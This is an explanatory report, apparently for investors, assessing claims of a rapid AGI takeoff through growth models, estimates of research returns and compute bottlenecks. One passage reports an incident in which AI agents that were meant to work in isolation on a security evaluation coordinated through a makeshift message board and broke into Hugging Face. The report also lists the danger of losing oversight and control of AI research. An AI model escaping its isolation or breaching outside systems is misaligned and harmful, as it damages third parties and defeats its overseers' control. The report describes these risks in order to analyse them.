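# Claims of a Rapid AGI Takeoff: The Arguments, the Evidence and How Investors and Analysts Can Assess Them

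## What a takeoff claim says

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People who expect a rapid takeoff mostly argue that AI will take over the research that improves AI, that each better system will do this research better still, and that progress that now takes years will take months. The statistician I. J. Good made the core of this argument in 1959. In September, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) called on governments to prepare urgently for a rapid takeoff. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most advanced systems.

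The claim combines several propositions. Some already have a good deal of evidence and others have almost none, so an analyst who accepts or rejects all of them will probably be wrong about some.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans on nearly all cognitive tasks. Some definitions are more demanding than others, which is partly why people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone such as AGI. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from human level to far above it, regardless of when that happens.

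Most predictions of a short takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement. AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three such feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip design or chip production. The software loop can run fastest, because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

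A forecast of when AGI will arrive does not imply how fast AI will improve afterwards. One analyst can expect AGI in 2028 followed by slow, expensive progress, because better systems will still need new chips, more power and slow experiments. Another can expect AGI in 2060 and systems far beyond human ability within weeks of it. The usual vocabulary obscures this difference. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* describes its author's long-held assumption that a slow takeoff meant one that took more calendar time, when people were using the phrase to mean a smooth one. A smooth takeoff could take less calendar time than an abrupt one, and the author weakly expects that it would.

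The date of AGI and the speed of takeoff are linked in one way, because automating AI research may not require AGI. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate this research before most other work, because it happens almost entirely on computers, success is clearly measurable, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's. If so, the loop could begin while AI still fails at many ordinary jobs, and a fast takeoff would bring AGI sooner.

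### Five steps from the laboratory to asset prices

For an investor the full claim has five steps, and different evidence bears on each.

| Step | What has to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | AI systems do most or all of the work of building better AI systems | Benchmark trends, controlled experiments with researchers and programmers, AI companies' figures on their own work, expert forecasts |
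| The loop sustains itself | Each improvement makes enough further improvement possible to keep progress from fading | Growth models, historical returns to research, studies of how far computing power limits experiments |
| Capabilities rise far beyond human level | The loop runs long enough, and across enough kinds of task, before it meets a limit | Trends in the length and difficulty of tasks AI can complete, forecasts of the gap between milestones |
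| The economy changes quickly | Firms, regulators and supply chains put the new capabilities to use within a few years | Adoption surveys, output and employment statistics, economists' models of bottlenecks |
| Identifiable assets gain or lose | Gains and losses fall on owners whom investors can pick out in advance, at prices that do not yet reflect them | Interest rates, share prices, capital spending, the structure of competition |

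People disagree even about how to interpret the facts on automation. AI researchers use AI in their work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see this as the early stages of a self-improvement loop, while others see a change as mundane as the move from paper to digital spreadsheets. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) sets a much stricter threshold, an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He gives that a 60% or higher chance by the end of 2028. His estimate provides a timeline for only the first of the table's five rows.

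Each step depends on the ones before it, so the probability of the whole chain falls faster than it may seem to. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones hold, is giving the whole chain about 33%. But multiplying can also mislead, because some effects don't require every earlier step. AI could change wages and productivity a great deal without any self-sustaining loop. Asset prices respond to expectations, so the last step can happen years before the others, then reverse if they don't follow. Chip makers profit from spending on the attempt whether or not it succeeds.

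### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could have it design a better one, and "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Good (1965) gave a fuller version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

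The first part of Good's argument is hard to fault. The problem is the repetition, in which a first AI creates a second, which creates a third, and so on. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good left this part implicit. Each machine can improve on the last without causing an explosion. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, the machines keep getting better for ever but never gain more than 20 points in total. Whether the gains shrink or grow is an empirical question that no definition of ultraintelligence can settle.

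Good also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted that forecast when he made his own at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily. Aware that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for decades, he added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed. Vinge also described how his forecast could fail, which few forecasters of the time did. Hardware trends would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the complex design work needed to sustain them, and the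 world would have very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence.

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute debated whether the change would be sudden or gradual in a long exchange of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted the exchange. Hanson imagined a firm, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade a venture capitalist that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

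Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be tools for making better tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights that accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and that a small group with a head start cannot supply them alone.

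Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count. He argued that people had improved their tools for millennia while the brain doing the improving stayed the same. An AI able to redesign itself would change what produces the improvements, so past growth curves would be a poor guide. Hanson answered that being able to rewrite oneself does not mean knowing how to do it usefully. He also said that the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar proportions, whereas Yudkowsky's theory implied that the first increase should have been far larger than the others. Yudkowsky conceded that his case rested on analogy and could support only qualitative predictions, and in 2008 neither man had any data on AI doing AI research.

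In the exchange, Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest, which bears directly on the last row of the table. The gap widens when early wins help to secure later ones and when designs depend on a few crucial choices. It narrows when information leaks and when firms share standards. When firms need inputs from one another, some of a winner's gains go to its suppliers. An investor could accept a takeoff claim in full and still not know whether to expect one dominant company or a whole industry that does well.

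The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the speeds their common names in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains that he measured takeoff by the time between human-level AI and superintelligent AI. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The group adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

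The estimated chance of a fast takeoff depends a good deal on where the measurement starts. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote the September 2026 paper, measured takeoff from when AI could do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could do 100%. He gave about a 50% chance that this would take under three years. When he counted from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks instead, the chance fell to about 30%. Both estimates came from the same view of the future. He expected AI to automate AI research first, so by the time it could do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, it would already have passed 20% of AI research tasks.

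### Christiano's output-doubling test

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based on world output, which statisticians already measure. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. It is fast if the one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete. At growth of 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double. World output has never doubled in four years, which would take growth of roughly 19% a year, or in one year, which would take 100%.

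Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expected a slow takeoff. He argued that people usually build a slightly worse version of a technology first, and that a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would already transform the economy. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that the disagreement is about what happens before powerful AGI exists. He thought weaker systems would have radically changed the world by then. Critics respond that a slightly worse technology may have a much smaller effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have brains much like ours but no industry. Christiano replied that evolution never selected apes for economic usefulness, whereas engineers do aim for it, so it should rise more smoothly in AI.

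A takeoff that is "slow" in this sense can still be alarmingly fast. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* takes a case in which AI output triples every year and AI substitutes perfectly for human labour. If human output stays constant and AI output starts at just over 1% of it, total output grows by about 2% in the first year, 7% in the second, 20% in the third and 50% in the fourth, then doubles in the fifth. Output almost exactly doubles over the first four years, and any ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. This economy therefore passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, yet its growth three years before the one-year doubling would have looked like a strong year in a fast-developing country.

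The test is also of limited use to anyone tracking AI companies because it measures only effects on the economy. AI could far exceed human ability inside a few laboratories while output statistics barely moved.

### The claim as of September 2026

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a sharp acceleration in AI progress, caused by AI itself, that fits years' worth of advances into "months or less". The definition specifies no level of capability or rate of economic growth. A takeoff lasting months falls within Bostrom's moderate class.

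They focus on explosions driven by software alone, and their argument starts with the size of the research workforce. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models used around 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the labour of 20 million researchers, though they allow that the number could be ten times higher or lower. Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's systems, which nobody can yet check.

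That workforce then builds more efficient and capable successors, which enlarge the workforce again. The paper calculates that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, but only if historical estimates of the returns to research continue to hold and no other bottleneck appears.

The paper describes three dangers. The first is that AI capabilities could advance faster than society can adapt. AI may speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, for example, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine. The second is that people could lose oversight of the research, and with it control of the systems. The paper cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents from a group of roughly 1,200, meant to work in isolation on a security evaluation, coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into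 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The third danger is political, because a state or company could turn a modest lead into a decisive one and escape the checks that rivals, courts and legislatures now impose.

The paper raises substantial doubts, which press summaries tend to shorten. It reports that productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion. It describes the evidence on whether computing power would hold back the loop as mixed, and has no direct evidence on whether long training runs would. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does so generally. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. That last doubt concerns the economic step, and the paper does not attempt the step to particular assets.

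The company researchers signed the paper in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). They see internal data that outsiders do not, but their employers gain when investors believe that transformative AI is close. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence than the data would be.

The paper calls for governments to watch for the start of an explosion by tracking the share of research contributions that come from AI systems and how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. It sets no threshold for either measure, and an endnote leaves a precise definition to future work.

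## Growth models of AI improving AI

Good's argument did not establish whether the gains from one machine to the next would shrink or grow. Economists have long studied the same question in other fields, where past discoveries make researchers more productive but new ones get harder to find. Most current models of takeoff adapt that work to AI. These models can't show whether a takeoff will happen, because several of their inputs are guesses, but they narrow the disagreement to a few measurable quantities.

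### The basic model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the idea with a deliberately simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same hardware can run two systems. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The two systems then need three months and the four that follow need four and a half, so progress slows even though the number of systems keeps growing. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, the two systems finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The tipping point between slowing down and speeding up is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the last.

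The general version replaces papers with research input, R, and tracks the level of software, S. Software doubles when the same hardware can do twice as much useful cognitive work. Its growth rate is

growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

where k is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much, and at lower values they partly duplicate one another's work.

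While people do the research, R depends on how many of them companies hire. After full automation AI systems supply all of it, so on fixed hardware R rises in proportion to S. Putting S in place of R gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because each improvement then raises the growth rate, and slows if λ is smaller. Researchers usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to software research. This ratio is also roughly the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles, so researchers can estimate it from the history of human research, before AI has automated anything.

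If λ = 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes 4 months, each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold improvement) | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 98 months | 19 months | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | 40 months | 4 months | No limit |
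| 1.2 | 0.89 | 25 months | 1.4 months | 37 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 13 months | About 5 days | 14 months |

In the last column, where r is 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into about 37 months. Nobody expects this to happen, because there must be some limit to what software can do with a given amount of hardware. No program could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top human expert, for example. As software approaches that limit, r has to fall below 1 and eventually to 0. The model can describe some of the growth before then, but it can't be used to estimate where the limit is.

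The table also shows that an explosion would be hard to recognise early. In the first year, software completes two doublings if r is 0.8 and three if r is 1.2, even though progress slows in the first case and accelerates in the second.

Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson describe a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They think this is perhaps similar to how much leading AI systems have recently improved each year from software, better chips and higher spending combined. The improvement would also start from systems that could already do AI research.

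### What past research suggests about r

The best evidence on r comes from image recognition. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that between 2012 and 2022 the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. It compared this with growth in the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of optimisation), 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (in which AI learns by trial and error) and 3.5 for programs that solve a common type of logic problem.

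These figures need adjusting before they can be applied to automated AI research. Eth and Davidson first raised them to a range of about 1 to 4, because studies of training efficiency miss improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, as well as much of the gain in what AI can do. They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2, because computing power grew throughout the years in the data but is constant in their scenario. The threshold is well inside this range. They considered a software explosion "at least decently likely" but thought nobody could be confident either way.

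They also answered two practical objections. One is that training a leading model can take months, which could delay every round of AI improving AI. They replied that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still leave a tenfold gain for building a more powerful model. They expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

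The other objection is that researchers need more and more computing power for experiments. Eth and Davidson reply that efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Large numbers of automated AI researchers could also design experiments better, catch bugs before running them and stop them once they had the important results. Eth and Davidson still regard the question as open.

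In August 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden published a more detailed estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They also began with Epoch's 1.4, then made five adjustments:

- They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
- They raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run.
- They cut it to 3, because the computing power available for experiments would stop growing.
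- They cut it to 1.7, because researchers would no longer have ever-larger hardware on which to find new, easy improvements.
- They cut it to 1.2, because ideas would probably be harder to find by 2030.

Each of these steps is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. If they had left out the doubling for capability and kept the other steps in proportion, r would have been about 0.6, and the explosion would fade. They checked the case where software improvements only make AI cheaper to run and got an r of 1 to 2, but that check omits the last three cuts. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 represents the uncertainty better than the median does.

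The doubling for capability also treats a cleverer AI as equivalent to some larger number of less clever ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this view, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper instead treats efficiency and capability separately. Efficiency gives a company more AI labour from the same chips, much like population growth, while capability increases the share of research tasks that AI can do. In that case, a company could have millions of AI researchers but none able to do the hardest tasks.

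### How much progress could fit into a year

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates. The amount of progress also depends on how fast the loop starts and how much room software has to improve. Davidson and Houlden simulated an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They held computing power constant and assumed that nobody would pause the work for safety checks or legal advice. They then ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges:

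| Input | Low | Median | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times | Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | History of image recognition, with adjustments |
| Room for improvement, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 | Comparison with human learning, with a good deal of guesswork |
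| Value of extra parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumptions about duplicated work and reliance on experiments |

The company in this scenario has 900 times as much research labour as before, but the median speed-up is only eightfold, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate effort and share the same computing power for experiments. The last row reflects both effects. With p at 0.3, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by about 23%.

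Their estimates of the initial speed-up varied a lot. Five AI researchers' answers implied about a tenfold speed-up when they were asked for one overall figure, and about 28-fold when they were asked to estimate its sources one by one. The economic model gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

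The room for improvement is even less certain. They took an estimate that a human lifetime of learning requires about 10^24 calculations, and assumed that training the first AI able to automate research would take about 10^28. On those figures, AI training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They then multiplied this by a further 10,000 to 10 billion to account for ways to beat human learning, such as better teaching material and far more of it than anyone could study in a lifetime. In the simulation, r falls steadily as software improvements use up this room.

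The results gave a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance for more than ten years. Three years is about the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden thought 30 years of progress in one year would need a radically new approach to AI. The takeoff they forecast is much slower than one lasting days or weeks, which Bostrom considered plausible, but still very fast.

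The 60% estimate depends heavily on the assumed initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to more computing power. For software alone to deliver three years of progress in one, it would have to advance at six times its recent pace. Their range for the initial speed-up already implies about a 60% chance of a factor above six. Acceleration after that is gentle in the median case. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, each doubling initially takes about 97% as long as the last, compared with 89% in the earlier example. Someone who thinks full automation would only double the pace of software research would therefore give a much lower estimate, even with r a little above 1.

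Two variants of the model gave broadly similar results. Allowing for the time needed to retrain models hardly changed the forecast. A gradual build-up to full automation raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 18% to 32%, but the authors attribute the increase to the more aggressive inputs they used. They would trust the results to one significant figure at most. The model holds computing power constant, which makes the forecast conservative because companies would probably keep buying chips.

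### Why the time round the loop matters

When r stays above 1, the basic model produces a curve with a vertical asymptote, meaning that it rises to infinity by a particular date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord finds that this result depends heavily on how researchers set up the equations.

Most of these models use power laws, in which capability, A, increases at a rate proportional to A raised to some power. Under a power law, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote, where A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that other equations can produce faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote. If A increases at a rate of A × log A, its percentage growth rate keeps rising, so it grows faster than any exponential, but the rate rises too slowly for A to reach infinity at any finite date. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more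 productive as their number rose, because they learn a little from one another.

Only a narrow set of equations produces this, so on its own it would be a mathematical curiosity. It becomes much more important once a model includes the time feedback takes. AI developers must design, train and deploy a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

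Ord proves that an asymptote requires exactly two things, that the times taken by successive trips add up to a finite total and that the gains in capability do not. If every trip takes at least a week, only a finite number can happen before any given date, so an asymptote is impossible however large the finite gain from each trip. If the first trip takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on, infinitely many trips fit into two years, and adding the same fixed amount of capability each time is enough to reach infinity. The trips must also shorten quickly enough, because if they take a year, then a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, the total time still grows without limit.

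A falling doubling time can mislead people because it depends on both how long each trip around the loop takes and how much capability grows on that trip. If every trip takes six months and successive trips multiply capability by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, the doubling time falls from six months to about three weeks by the fourth trip and keeps falling, but capability remains finite at every date.

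Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times could approach zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools contribute only a small part of the model's capability. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing today's chipmaking technology could take decades. Ord points out that this limits Eth and Davidson's answer on training time, since training runs can get shorter only until they reach some minimum. He finds it quite plausible that progress would instead accelerate while automation shortened the loop, settle into a faster but steady exponential once the loop could not get shorter, and then level off as AI approached some limit.

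For most investors, the speed of progress before any asymptote matters far more than whether the asymptote exists. Ord notes that if automation made progress ten times faster and never sped it up further, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

His results also limit what anyone can learn from a trend. If a capability measure grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the pattern would fit an explosion with or without an asymptote. Near the threshold, small differences in returns lead to very different outcomes, and measurements of AI capability are too noisy to detect those differences. The shape of a trend also depends on the scale used. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord suggests that governments might require leading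 AI companies to report their generation times, which are easier to interpret than most capability scores.

### Loops with many links

The basic model reduces the process of AI research to one ratio. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) breaks that process into links that researchers can study separately. The lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities of advanced AI systems, and most of his co-authors are at universities.

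In the baseline model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raised capability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capability raised the flow of new improvements by 0.8%, the loop's strength would be 0.4. The model adds to this the direct effect of past discoveries, which can make new ones easier or harder to find. If the total exceeds 1, progress accelerates without any increase in staff, computing power or other outside inputs.

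Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. They use "intelligence explosion" only when capabilities reach infinity in finite time, a far stronger condition than the one Chan and colleagues use.

Because the elasticities multiply, one small elasticity weakens the whole feedback loop, and an elasticity that is large today can shrink later. If AI speeds up only part of the work, for example, the rest will limit overall progress. Imagine a training process with two stages that each use 50 units of computing power. If AI makes one stage 100 times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. The process is then only about twice as efficient, and further improvements to that stage will save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in spurts for this reason, as AI exhausts the improvements it is good at finding.

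They also distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. The loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could therefore improve faster and faster at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as programming, mathematics and games, while making slow progress on most other work. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in broad capabilities. An investor who bought shares expecting AI to soon transform most industries could lose money even if the loop occurs.

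Revenue can also create a feedback loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for the chips and data to improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening within AI companies. But outside investment still funds most of these companies' spending, so investors' expectations help determine how fast the loop runs.

Adding loops of this kind makes sustained acceleration easier. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between research fields with feedback through economic output. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. As in the basic model, the equations must have stopped describing the real world by then, so the date is not a forecast of when growth will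 explode.

The software loop, which is the fastest, seems to be the least certain. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Someone who rejects a takeoff lasting months could therefore still expect one lasting years, as more factories and power stations are built.

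### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure how strong the loop is now. They rearranged their condition into three factors, which must multiply to more than 1:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms

The return to research is the same ratio as r. The estimate comes from comparing growth rates. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, while research staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled, which gives a return of about 1.

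They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Scores have risen by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, and they assumed that an equal gain in algorithms has the same effect. On these figures, the loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15% (1/6.5 is about 0.15).

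They estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point and concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but appeared to be getting stronger. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff have since reported that it makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made staff more than nine times as productive.

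Some problems with this estimate suggest the true figure is lower than 9%. The fourfold gain is self-reported by staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also covers only people's own work, and research depends on computing power too. On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. The authors think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

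The threshold is just as uncertain. The threefold annual improvement in algorithms comes from a 2024 study of the main training stage. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold for the whole development process. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would mean the loop already sustains itself. Research inputs may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that the loop falls short, but it gives analysts a useful formula to update as better estimates become available.

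The paper came out on 15 September 2026, before METR's November findings about Anthropic. AI companies hold most of the figures it lacks, including how fast their algorithms now improve and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The paper found no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI systems for their own research.

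## Why the loop could stall and the economy could lag

An AI company that automated its research would have far more researchers, but its stock of chips would grow only as fast as it could buy them. The basic model combines labour and computing power into one research input, so it can't show what happens when one grows much faster than the other. This is the main technical objection to a software explosion. Other critics distrust the historical data behind r. Still others accept that the loop may work but expect the rest of the economy to respond slowly.

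### More researchers, same chips

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI separate the two inputs with a standard formula from economics:

research input = K^ε × L^(1−ε)

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and ε measures how much research depends on compute. In competitive markets, ε should equal the share of their research budgets that companies spend on compute. Ho and Whitfill guess that this share is between 59% and 75%, and use about two thirds.

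Automation increases L, but on fixed hardware K stays the same. Progress then accelerates only if (1 − ε) × r > 1, rather than r > 1. If ε is two thirds, r must be above 3, and an r of 1.2 gives an effective return of only 0.4. In the earlier example, where the first doubling of software takes four months, ten doublings would take about 25 years instead of 25 months.

Dividing Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 by three gives a figure that is slightly too low, because they had already cut their estimate by a quarter to allow for experiment compute that stops growing. Replacing their cut with the threefold one gives about 0.5, which is still well below the threshold.

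Ho and Whitfill's formula also assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. This elasticity is higher when one input can more easily replace the other. The table shows how much the elasticity matters for a company like the one Davidson and Houlden simulated, which gets 900 times as much research labour, if compute starts with a two-thirds share.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research input with 900 times the labour | Research input with unlimited labour |
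|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (labour replaces compute poorly) | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 (Ho and Whitfill's formula) | 9.7 times | No limit |
| 2 (labour replaces compute well) | 114 times | No limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, the loop must eventually fade on fixed hardware, whatever r is. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that the objection assumes an elasticity below 1, which is far from obvious.

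The middle row is close to the eightfold initial speed-up that Davidson and Houlden assumed. So someone can expect automation to make research much faster at first and still expect the gains to fade.

In their Forethought paper, Davidson and Eth reply that researchers can get more out of the same chips, which amounts to a case for high substitution between research labor and computing power. Their argument depends on methods that succeed in small experiments also succeeding in full-sized models. It is weak if researchers have to test the important ideas at nearly full scale, because the largest training runs use as much computing power as a company can spare, however efficient its software is.

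Better judgement about which experiments to run may also matter more than faster coding. Faster coding soon produces more experiments than the chips can run, while better judgement gets more out of the same chips. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed takeoff scenarios, surveyed AI researchers about the value of this judgement. Their central estimate was that replacing typical research judgement with the best human judgement would make algorithms improve 3.7 times as fast. The largest source of uncertainty in their forecasts of takeoff speed is how quickly AI's own judgement will improve.

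Companies would also keep buying chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says the evidence is stronger for this slower loop than for the software loop, because twice as many chips can run twice as many AI workers, which might earn almost twice the revenue.

### Why estimates of r are weak

Ho and Whitfill estimated r in two ways and found serious problems with both.

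One method measured research effort by counting published papers, as earlier studies had done. Its central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the uncertainty ranges also included values below that threshold. Counting papers within one field also misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a way of passing information around network layers that owes much to computer vision research.

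The other method used data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient to train. With compute weighted at two thirds, these figures put r just below 1, or at about 0.3 after the adjustment for fixed hardware. This method leaves out academics and researchers at other companies, whose work OpenAI also uses. Ho and Whitfill think inputs probably grew more slowly in academia, so including it would raise r.

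The measure of output is just as weak. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume software progressed at a constant pace. Progress may have sped up when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. One forecaster on the AI Futures team used almost the same growth rates for OpenAI's staff and compute, but estimated that algorithms were improving tenfold a year. Putting tenfold into Ho and Whitfill's formula gives an r of about 2, or 0.7 after the adjustment for fixed hardware. Algorithms would have to improve about 30-fold a year for the adjusted figure to reach 1. The same forecaster's estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index ranged from about eightfold to 30-fold a year, depending on which models the analysis included.

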